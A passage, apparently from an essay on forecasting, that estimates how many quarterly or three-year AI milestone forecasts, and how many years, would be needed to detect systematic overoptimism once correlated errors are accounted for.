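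The earlier calculations showed that 80% power requires 38 independent median dates to detect a typical overrun of 50%. It requires 29 forecasts made at 80% probability if the events happen only 60% of the time, and about 110 if they happen 70% of the time.

Forecasts from the same quarter wouldn't be fully independent, because a chip shortage or a failed training run could delay several milestones at once. If a company published ten forecasts a quarter and each pair had a correlation of 0.1, the ten would carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones. Detecting a typical overrun of 50% would then take two years of forecasts, and distinguishing 80% from 70% would take just over five. For comparison, the State of AI Report took eight years to build its record of 69 predictions, and it added only nine for 2027.

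Quarterly goals would mostly reveal bias about the near future, and a company that is realistic about its next product could still be far too hopeful about the next decade. To test longer forecasts, developers would have to publish those too. Suppose a company published ten three-year forecasts at a time, with the same correlation within each batch, and waited for one batch to resolve before making the next. It would need eight batches, or 24 years, to detect a typical overrun of 50%. Twelve companies with separate records could supply more forecasts in that time, but their errors would also be correlated if the companies all depended on the same advances in AI.
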